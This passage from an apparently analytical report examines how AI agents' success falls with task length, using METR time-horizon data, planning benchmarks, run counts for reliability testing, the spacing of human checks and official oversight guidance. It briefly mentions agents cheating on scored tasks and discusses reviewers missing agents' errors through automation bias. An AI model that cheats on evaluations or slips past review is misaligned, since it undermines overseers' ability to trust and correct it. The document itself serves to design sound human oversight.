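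The benchmark also showed a drop unrelated to plan length. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the list of available ones, GPT-5's rate of correct complete plans fell from 77% to 55%, while its next-action score fell only from 85% to 79%. An agent that plans well with a few tools may therefore plan much worse with more, even on the same jobs.

### Gaps in the tests of the strongest models

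None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The comparisons that are most informative about causes also used the weaker models of their time. Su and colleagues used models from 2025, and the tests comparing direct planning with translation used fast or small models. Corrêa and colleagues tested the strongest planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but gave it no tools and only one attempt per problem.

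We therefore don't know whether a current model would show a drop like DeepSeek-V4-Flash's at several hundred actions, or a slow decline like Qwen3.6's. To find out, researchers could have one strong model attempt the same problems in four ways, many times at each problem size: writing the plan directly, translating for a solver, writing a program, and acting with feedback. The shortest-plan version of Blocksworld would also be worth testing this way, because Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and the easy method that Gemini used doesn't find the shortest one.

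## How steep is the drop on real software work, and can it be foreseen?

Researchers can lengthen a puzzle or scheduling problem while changing little else, and some models go from mostly right to mostly wrong when the length doubles. On real software tasks, success rates fall much more gradually with length, but those rates are averages over many different tasks. On any single task, an agent often succeeds every time or fails every time, so a particular kind of work can have a sudden limit that doesn't show in the average.

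### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that a program can score. Its 2025 set had 170 tasks and its early 2026 set has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives examples of different lengths:

| Task | Time for a skilled human |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
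| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script to convert data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR times a task by paying professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt it. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks in the 2026 set, METR has no usable times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

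An agent then attempts each task several times without help. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR has since launched six per task. Each run either passes or fails. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. The curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

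ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β* (ln *h* − ln *t*)

This is METR's curve from the section on hazard, rewritten in terms of odds, with the same symbols. The odds are even when *t* equals *h*, the 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Setting the left-hand side to ln 4 and solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = *h* / 4<sup>1/*β*</sup>

If *β* is 1, each halving of the task's length doubles the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour then succeeds on 67% of half-hour tasks (odds of 2 to 1) and 80% of 15-minute tasks (4 to 1). It succeeds on 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

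### Horizons from 2025 to late 2026

In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same pace.

METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. By then, the set had few tasks that were hard for the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's published data, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the set has few very long tasks and none over 30 hours. METR warns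 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues tried to address this in an update published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take humans far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, much closer to the original paper's 143 days for 2024 models than to its long-run figure of 207 days.

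Models did worse when a task called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on tasks that a program can score may therefore be much too long for work that needs judgement.

The evidence on steepness comes from the earlier task sets, so it covers only models released up to early 2026. Newer models will have longer horizons.

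### Why the measured decline is so gradual

METR's success curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length. So if the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, tasks must become 16 to 36 times longer for success to fall from 80% to 20%. With a constant hazard, the same fall would take only a sevenfold increase in task length.

Some of this gradualness comes from the way METR fitted the curve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), Alexander Barry of METR explains that until that month the calculation penalized steep curves, which METR now considers a mistake. The penalty made every curve somewhat too shallow and generally made 80% horizons too short. When Zhao refitted the 2025 data without it, 15 of 32 models had a *β* above 1, which means their 50% horizon was less than four times their 80% horizon. For GPT-5, *β* was 1.11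 and the ratio was about 3.5, close to the 3.1 that a constant hazard gives.

Opus 4.6, by contrast, seems to decline gradually as tasks get longer. Its 80% horizon on the 2026 tasks was about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. Barry shows how much this result depends on very easy tasks. He changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the agent's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

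METR's curve allows almost no failures on very short tasks. If an agent fails a few of them for some odd reason, the whole curve has to flatten to fit those failures. A flatter curve has a shorter 80% horizon. Near the upper end of the task set, it also has a longer 50% horizon, because there are no harder tasks to limit the estimate. With the odd failures removed, the ratio of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon falls from about ten to a little over four.

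These differences in steepness between models may not mean much. Barry fitted the curves in about a dozen ways and tested how well each predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The best one gave every model the same steepness, so these data show little sign that newer models decline more or less gradually than older ones.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, making an abrupt limit look like a gradual decline. Suppose an agent can do every task that actually takes a person under an hour and none that takes longer. If METR has recorded a 90-minute task as taking 30 minutes and a 40-minute task as taking two hours, the agent will appear to fail a 30-minute task and succeed at a two-hour one.

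Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With that much noise in the task lengths, an agent with a single abrupt limit would appear to have an 80% horizon about half as long as its 50% horizon, or slightly less. The measured gap between the two horizons is considerably larger, so noise can explain only part of it.

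The curve can't show what accounts for the rest. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of maths and programming problems and compared METR's curve with a constant-hazard curve. The two curves gave similar model rankings and similar horizons. The study treats METR's curve as a convenient description, not an explanation of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

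### Agents tend to solve a task every time or never

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative than the curve. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result. In METR's data, this happened in 83% of the sets of runs. It would happen in about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human.

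Agreement by chance is as high as 60% because many of the tasks are far too easy or far too hard for the agent attempting them, so its runs tend to agree anyway. An agent with a 99% chance of success on a task passes all eight runs 92% of the time. If its chance is 50%, all eight runs agree less than 1% of the time.

Results near an agent's horizon are therefore more informative. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed in every run on another third. The results on the remaining third were mixed. If the agent had had an even chance of success on each run, six runs would all have agreed on about 3% of tasks, compared with the two-thirds that METR observed.

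Zhao reports a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that gives a similar picture across many models. He estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. The ordinary 50% horizon was, on average, about 2.3 or 2.4 times as long. If an agent either always or never solved a given task, the two lengths would be the same. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, an agent would need an 84% chance per run to pass four in a row half the time, and the ordinary horizon would be at least five times as long on a curve with *β* of 1 or less. His figure lies between these extremes.

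An agent that passes all six runs may still not always succeed, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing each run would pass all six about half the time. Some of the agreement between runs could also come from the shared server faults mentioned earlier. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear difference in how often both succeeded. But the test would usually have missed a modest effect, so batch faults may still account for a little of the agreement.

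### How abrupt limits can produce a smooth average

An average over many kinds of task can hide sudden limits. Suppose that, for each kind of task, an agent always succeeds up to a certain task length and always fails beyond it. Suppose also that these limits are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 minutes to 10 hours, so that as many kinds of task have limits between 10 and 20 minutes as between 2 and 4 hours.

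The agent succeeds on a task of *t* minutes only if the limit for that kind of task is longer than *t*. Ten hours is 600 minutes, or 60 times 10 minutes, so for lengths in this range the share of tasks it can do is

*P* = ln(600/*t*) / ln(60)

Half the limits lie above the geometric mean of 10 and 600 minutes, which is about 77 minutes. That is the agent's 50% horizon.

| Human time | Average success | Kind with a 40-minute limit | Kind with a 3-hour limit |
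|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 hours | 39% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 hours | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The average falls by the same 17 percentage points each time task length doubles, so that column gives no sign of a sudden drop. But an overseer who gives this agent only tasks of the first kind will see it succeed on every 30-minute task and fail on every one-hour task, where the average would have led them to expect a fall from 73% to 56%.

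The 80% horizon in this example is about 23 minutes, and the 50% horizon is 3.4 times as long. Spreading the limits more widely makes the decline more gradual. If the limits ran from 10 minutes to about 17 hours, the 50% horizon would be four times as long as the 80% horizon, and if they ran to about 65 hours, it would be six times as long. A wide enough spread of limits can thus produce the ratio METR reported in 2025, even though each individual drop is completely abrupt.

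Agreement between runs in METR's data shows that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. The data don't show that an agent would start failing if a task it can do became slightly longer. An agent might fail a two-hour task every time because it can't read a file format the task uses, and it would then fail a ten-minute version too. To tell whether length causes the failures, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, as Zhao proposes.

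Steep limits and chance probably both play a part. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's collapse between 15 and 30 actions in the scheduling problems shows that at least some kinds of planning have steep limits on length. But a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon had mixed results. A fixed limit doesn't describe those tasks, because chance still matters and another attempt may succeed.

### How well does human time predict the limit?

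Over the full range of tasks, the time a task takes a human is a good predictor of whether an agent will succeed. In the original study, it accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in tasks' average success rates across all models. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and even a rough measure would predict that an agent will do better at picking a file name than at a day of programming. Human time is less helpful for jobs near the edge of what the agent can do, which are the ones an overseer usually has to decide about.

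Success rates vary widely among the machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench, even though METR rates all of them at eight hours. According to figures in Barry's note, Claude Opus 4.5 always succeeded on one of the five tasks in the 2026 set, never succeeded on another, and had success rates of 50%, 25% and 25% on the other three. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, succeeded in every run on the task that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and at least 86% of the time on those three.

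These few tasks also had a large effect on the headline result. When Barry left out all the publicly available tasks, including these five, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the fall came from leaving out RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

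Nguyen and Fithian tried to measure difficulty more directly with *item-response theory*, a set of methods that exam designers use to estimate how hard each question is from who gets it right. They gave each of the 26 AI systems in their data an ability and each task a difficulty. A task's difficulty was the amount typical for its human time, plus two adjustments for what human time misses, one for its family of similar tasks and one for the task itself.

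For the first part, they replaced METR's straight line with a *spline*, a curve that can bend to fit the data, which is how they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. On all 12 measures, the new model predicted results for task families left out of the fit better than the straight line did, though for most individual AI systems the improvement was too small to be certain.

Most of the improvement came from older systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems in the data, the flexible curve and the straight line nearly coincide. This is reassuring only up to about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could level off or rise steeply beyond that. The much longer tasks in METR's November update are in this range.

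### Which task does an 80% horizon describe?

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% horizon" can mean either the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at tasks picked at random. In the example of abrupt limits, the first length is 77 minutes, because the agent always succeeds up to that point on a kind of task with a typical limit. The second is 23 minutes, because many kinds of task have shorter limits.

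The statistician Jonas Moss examined this difference in METR's data in February 2026. According to Zhao's summary, Moss let each task's difficulty vary randomly around what the time humans take would suggest, and found that the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on which of the two meanings is used. The 50% horizon changes much less, because unusually hard and unusually easy tasks roughly cancel out.

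An overseer who assigns mixed work without knowing which jobs are hard needs the shorter figure. One who assigns an agent a single familiar kind of job should use neither figure, because the agent's limit on that work could be well above or below both.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A single broken task could also change the estimate considerably.

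### Whose time counts?

A horizon in hours also depends on which humans METR times. Its professionals are new to each project. In the original study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software, and agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. A fix that takes an experienced maintainer 10 minutes may therefore be a task of 50 minutes to 3 hours on METR's scale, and an overseer who relies on the maintainer's estimate will expect too much of the agent.

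METR also counts only successful human attempts when measuring how long tasks take, although people failed nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks in the original study. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts, which raised agents' horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

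The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these recalculations. An error that makes every model's horizon twice as long doesn't change the growth rate, so METR's trend is better established than any single horizon. But someone deciding whether an agent can do a three-hour job needs to know that agent's horizon.

The real decline is probably somewhat steeper than METR's published curves show, even without separating tasks by type, because Barry's two corrections bring the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though Barry can't rule out that it has no effect.

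### What predicts failure better than length

A task's "messiness" also helps to predict failure. The original study scored its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on others of the same length. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test grades it.

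These differences may be very large on companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections convert models' scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's hours, so the gap includes conversion errors as well as real differences between the tasks. Even so, the gap is too large for an overseer to apply a METR horizon to other work without testing it.

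Results on closely related tasks are probably a better guide. In the original study, different models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. Results also tend to be similar for tasks from the same family. Repeated failures by an agent, or by a comparable model, at one kind of job are therefore a reason to expect failure on the next job of that kind, even if it is well within the agent's time horizon.

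A short trial can help locate an agent's limit for a particular kind of job. If the imaginary agent with abrupt limits succeeded at a 30-minute job and failed at an hour-long one of the same kind, its limit for that kind would lie between the two lengths. No amount of data on other kinds of job could show this. Real agents would need several runs at each length because some of their results are mixed. Those runs should use different jobs of the same kind, because running one job six times mostly repeats the same result and gives much less evidence about the next job than running six jobs once each.

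## How long an agent should work before someone checks

A trial on one kind of job can show roughly where an agent stops succeeding, but the overseer still has to decide how much of its work to leave unreviewed. One approach is to choose how often the work has to be right, then let the agent work alone only on jobs short enough that its measured reliability meets that standard. If the work has to be right 99% of the time, a published time horizon is little help, and someone has to measure how long those jobs can be.

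### From a 50% horizon to a 99% limit

Suppose an agent's 50% time horizon is 10 hours. (This is only an example. The best models of late 2026 can finish tasks that take people about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on METR's November update.) With a constant hazard, the formula from Ord's half-life paper gives

99% horizon = 600 minutes × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 9 minutes

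On METR's curve, a 99% chance of success means odds of 99 to 1. If the slope *β* is 0.8,

99% horizon = 600 minutes / 99<sup>1/0.8</sup> ≈ 2 minutes

The last column of the table uses a falling hazard with *k* = 0.6, the value that Ord considers typical of AI agents.

| Success required | Constant hazard | METR's curve, *β* = 0.8 | Falling hazard, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
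| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 38 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

At an 80% success rate, the longest limit is about twice the shortest. The ratio rises to 17 at 99% and nearly 80 at 99.9%. The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton (2026) compared METR's type of curve with the falling-hazard type on 14 models, and each type fitted better for seven of them. Hamilton estimates that telling the two types apart where success is almost certain would take more than 10,000 very easy tasks.

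Even if we knew the right type of curve, the 99% limit would still be uncertain. On METR's curve, changing the slope from 0.8 to 1 raises the limit from 2 minutes to 6. The 50% horizon is also uncertain, and Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the hazard is known to be constant, that interval puts the 99% limit anywhere from 5 minutes to almost an hour.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that task length hardly matters between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes both the 2-minute and 9-minute limits. An agent that succeeds on 99% of 2-minute tasks might therefore do almost as well on 30-minute ones, and a 2-minute limit would then leave most of its ability unused.

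Better models will lengthen these limits, but with a delay. Ord calculated that if the hazard is constant and horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If horizons double every four months, the delay is about two years. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.8, it is closer to three years.

### How many runs a limit needs

Measuring a low failure rate takes many runs. If an agent fails a fraction *f* of its jobs, it completes *n* independent jobs without a failure with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that *f* is below 1%, an overseer needs enough clean runs that an agent with a 1% failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

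0.99<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

For small failure rates, the number of clean runs is about 3 divided by the rate. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

An agent has to be much better than the required standard to have a good chance of passing such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time. The overseer should also set the number of runs in advance. If the count restarts after each failure, an agent that fails 1% of its jobs has a one in twenty chance of passing on each attempt, so it will eventually pass.

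The runs should cover different jobs, since repeated runs of one job mostly give the same result. Six clean runs on each of 50 jobs may be little better evidence than one clean run on each, which rules out only failure rates above about 6%. The jobs should also be about as long as the longest ones the agent will do alone, since shorter jobs wouldn't reveal an abrupt limit.

A few hundred runs are practical when a program can score them. METR makes about 1,000 runs for each model it evaluates. In theory they take about a day, but with restarts, repairs and human review of suspicious runs, the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. When a person has to judge each result, the main constraint is that person's time. At 10 minutes per result, 300 results take 50 hours.

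Much of this effort can be part of ordinary work. Overseers who review all of a new agent's jobs at first are already collecting the necessary data, provided they catch and record the failures. This also tests the agent on the jobs it will be used for. The approach works poorly for rare jobs, because an organisation that closes its accounts once a year would need 299 years to collect enough cases. For those jobs, a 99% limit isn't practical, and a person should review the result however well the agent has done so far.

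### How far apart to put the checks

An overseer can still assign a job that is too long for the agent to do alone by dividing it into stretches with checks between them. Frequent checks take time, but when checks are rare, an error can spoil a lot of work before anyone finds it.

Suppose a check costs as much as *V* steps of work, and errors occur at a constant rate *λ* per step. The overseer checks every *τ* steps. If the check finds an error, the agent has to redo the whole stretch. Spread over the stretch, the check costs *V*/*τ* for each step of work. The chance that a stretch contains an error is about *λτ*, and an error wastes all *τ* steps, so the expected loss is *λτ* × *τ* per stretch, or *λτ* per step. The total cost per step is

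*V*/*τ* + *λτ*

This is least when the two parts are equal, which gives

*τ* = √(*V*/*λ*)

For a check that costs 5 steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step, the best spacing is √5,000, or about 71 steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checks | Cost of redone work | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 2% | 27% |
| 35 | 14% | 4% | 18% |
| 71 | 7% | 7% | 14% |
| 141 | 4% | 14% | 18% |
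| 283 | 2% | 28% | 30% |

Regular checks save a lot of work on a long job. An agent with this error rate completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it started again from the beginning after each failure, it would do about 2.7 times the necessary work on average. With a check every 71 steps, it would do about 15% more work than necessary, including the checks.

The spacing between checks can be approximate. Checking at half or twice the best interval raises the overhead only from about 14% to 18%. An overseer who misjudges the error rate by a factor of four gets the spacing wrong by a factor of two, so a rough estimate of the error rate is enough. Estimating a 99% limit, by contrast, takes hundreds of runs.

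The formula assumes that errors within a stretch are unlikely. That assumption can fail when a person does the check, because a person's hour costs much more than an agent's, so *V* can be far larger than 5. A more careful version, which allows for stretches that fail more than once, replaces *τ*² = *V*/*λ* with *τ*² + *Vτ* = *V*/*λ*. With *V* = 5, the answer barely changes, from 71 steps to 68. With *V* = 500, it falls from 707 steps to 500. About 39% of those 500-step stretches would still contain an error, yet this is the cheapest interval if redoing work is the only harm an error does.

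If someone will act on a stretch of work before it is checked, and it therefore has to be right 99% of the time, an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step can do only about 10 steps, not 71. The two calculations serve different purposes, so an overseer needs to know which one applies to the job.

Checks should be closer together when errors are more frequent. Each time the error rate quadruples, the best interval halves, so at 1% per step it is 22 steps. In the earlier example of a rising error rate, the chance of error grows by 0.01 percentage points with every step. If each check gives the agent a fresh start that brings its error rate back down, the overhead per step is *V*/*τ* plus about 0.00005*τ*², and the best interval is about 37 steps. If checks don't bring the rate back down, the intervals have to keep getting shorter as the job goes on.

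**Actions that are hard to undo.** If undoing a wrong step takes ten times as much work as doing it, the loss term becomes 10*λτ*, and the best interval falls from 71 steps to 22. If it takes a hundred times as much work, the interval falls to 7. But some actions do all their harm at once. A payment to the wrong account does the same damage whether someone notices it after one step or after fifty, so more frequent checks don't help. The overseer has to approve such a payment before the agent makes it.

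These calculations also assume that a check finds every error, which depends on how someone carries it out.

### Objections to limits based on length

If agents fail because they have too much to keep track of, as the fourth view holds, the number of steps is a poor measure of risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved all of Song and Cai's puzzles at size 12 and almost none at size 15. An overseer who set a step limit after watching it solve the smaller puzzles would have had no warning that it would fail on the larger ones.

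This objection is strong against a single limit in hours or steps for all work. It is weaker against a limit measured on one kind of job, because the overseer can define the kind by whatever seems to matter, such as the number of files the agent has to change or the number of orders open at once. The test jobs then need to include some as large as the largest the agent will be given. A cap on length is still useful when the cause of failure is unknown, since it limits how much work an unnoticed error can spoil.

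Others would set limits by how much harm an action can do, regardless of how long the job takes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos does this with an agent that handles requests to its IT department. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

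| Type of request | Share | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests, status questions | 60% | Resolve them with the user; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| Failed connections between systems, changes to account lists | 30% | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix; an engineer approves it |
| Releases of live software, security changes | 10% | Nothing |

Harm is the better basis for deciding which actions need approval in advance. Such approvals may also be rare, since 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a 1,000-step job would need about 8 approvals, compared with the roughly 14 checks given by the spacing formula. But the 0.8% figure is an average over many customers, and an AI model classified the actions, so a particular agent could need far more approvals.

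But none of Dayos's questions concerns how often the agent is wrong. An agent that mishandles 5% of password resets does no lasting damage, but it leaves 50 of every thousand people who need a reset unable to work. The agent's error rate also determines how large a sample the reviewer has to audit and when the agent should no longer be allowed to do a task alone. IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, and lists the number of steps in a task as one factor that makes errors more likely. By that approach, an overseer needs limits based on how likely errors are as well as on how much harm they could do.

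Measurements also go out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded at a task that its predecessor always failed, and extra tools made GPT-5 plan worse. Each new combination of model, tools and instructions may therefore need its own few hundred test runs.

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a new review, and matching the review to the risk. A small wording change in the instructions may need only a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full one. An overseer can save some effort by keeping the old limit for a new model at first. Fifty-nine clean runs at that length would rule out a failure rate above 5%, which is enough to detect a serious decline but not to justify a longer limit. Where a mistake could do serious harm, the overseer shouldn't trust the new model as much as the old one until the full test is complete.

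### How people extend trust in practice

Few people set limits this way. The best available evidence on what they do instead comes from Anthropic's analysis of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

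Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action.

That is plausible, but the figures fit other explanations too. New users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, as the company acknowledges. People who had serious problems with the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave those who had trusted it with good results. Most importantly, the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

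The length of independent work that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then declined somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that it came partly from users' growing trust or ambition and not only from better models.

Less supervision doesn't always mean worse results. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by an AI model, doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic, which sells the agents, argues that they could handle more freedom than people generally give them. But users of a coding agent can usually test the result, which isn't true of much other work.

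People were less involved in harder jobs. On the public interface, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But if errors multiply, an unreviewed mistake is most likely in these longer jobs.

Extending trust after success is risky because the successes may be a poor guide to the next job. An agent with a 5% failure rate can still complete fifty sessions without failing, and if those sessions were all short, they are weak evidence about long ones. People are also likely to watch less closely as the successes add up. Computer Weekly quotes IMDA's definition of *automation bias* as the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked reliably in the past. Human factors researchers, who study how people work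 with machines, have long known this problem from aircraft cockpits and control rooms, where people who monitor highly reliable automation are prone to miss its rare failures.

Approving every action makes this problem worse. If an agent gets 0.1% of its steps wrong, its overseer sees about 999 good requests for each bad one and soon gets into the habit of approving them. To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a reviewer who rejects one action in a thousand may have caught the only error or missed nineteen others. An organisation can tell the difference by occasionally including requests it knows to be bad and counting how many the reviewers catch.

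### What official guidance asks for

In official guidance from 2026, the need for approval depends mainly on the kind of action. The cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two from the United States, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) in May. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the recommended practices include mandatory human approval for high-risk actions, close monitoring and deployment in phases. For repetitive tasks, the agencies also advise organisations to consider alternatives that may carry less risk than an agent. This advice fits the Tower of Hanoi results, where running a short program was more reliable than having a model make every move.

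Singapore's framework is more detailed. Its first version appeared in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is a guide to good practice that recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
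- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

Only the unusual-behaviour checkpoint could respond to an agent going wrong partway through a long job. The others depend on the type of action, so an agent that makes a series of small, reversible mistakes could work for hours without reaching any of them. IMDA does warn that one mistake can spread through later steps, and it recommends automatic monitoring alongside the approvals. Its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, tells organisations to avoid leaving the agent unsupervised "for extended periods", but doesn't specify how long that is.

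IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. For a complex job, letting a person edit the agent's plan before work starts may be more useful than asking for a yes or no. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the reviewer to write down a reason. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

IMDA advises testing before deployment whether the agent completes the whole task, follows the organisation's rules, uses the right tools in the right order, and copes with errors. It recommends repeating the tests on varied data, because an agent can behave differently each time and rare failures may be the serious ones. It doesn't specify a number of runs or a required success rate. An organisation could run each test five times and reasonably say it had followed the advice, but five runs without a failure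 can't rule out a failure rate of 45%.

After testing, IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, starting with trained users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. Singapore's Government Technology Agency began doing this with coding agents in October 2025. It first gave them only to its own staff, for non-critical systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested its safeguards against attack. It is now extending access to other agencies. It also lets users run the agents in isolated environments where some commands no longer need approval, so reviewers have fewer requests to read.

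## Checking steps and watching for signs of failure during a run

Checks help only if they find the errors, however well an overseer spaces them. Dividing a long job into short, checked steps makes each step quick to repeat and keeps an error found there from spreading to later steps. The million-step Tower of Hanoi experiment is an extreme example of this approach.

### One move at a time

Meyerson and colleagues chose each move by a vote among separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, accepting an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. Each call returned one move and the resulting position. The calls for the next move were given that position but not the earlier history, so old text couldn't build up in the context.

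Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

A job of *s* steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every vote. For the job to succeed with probability *t*, the lead has to be at least

*k* = ln(*t*<sup>−1/*s*</sup> − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

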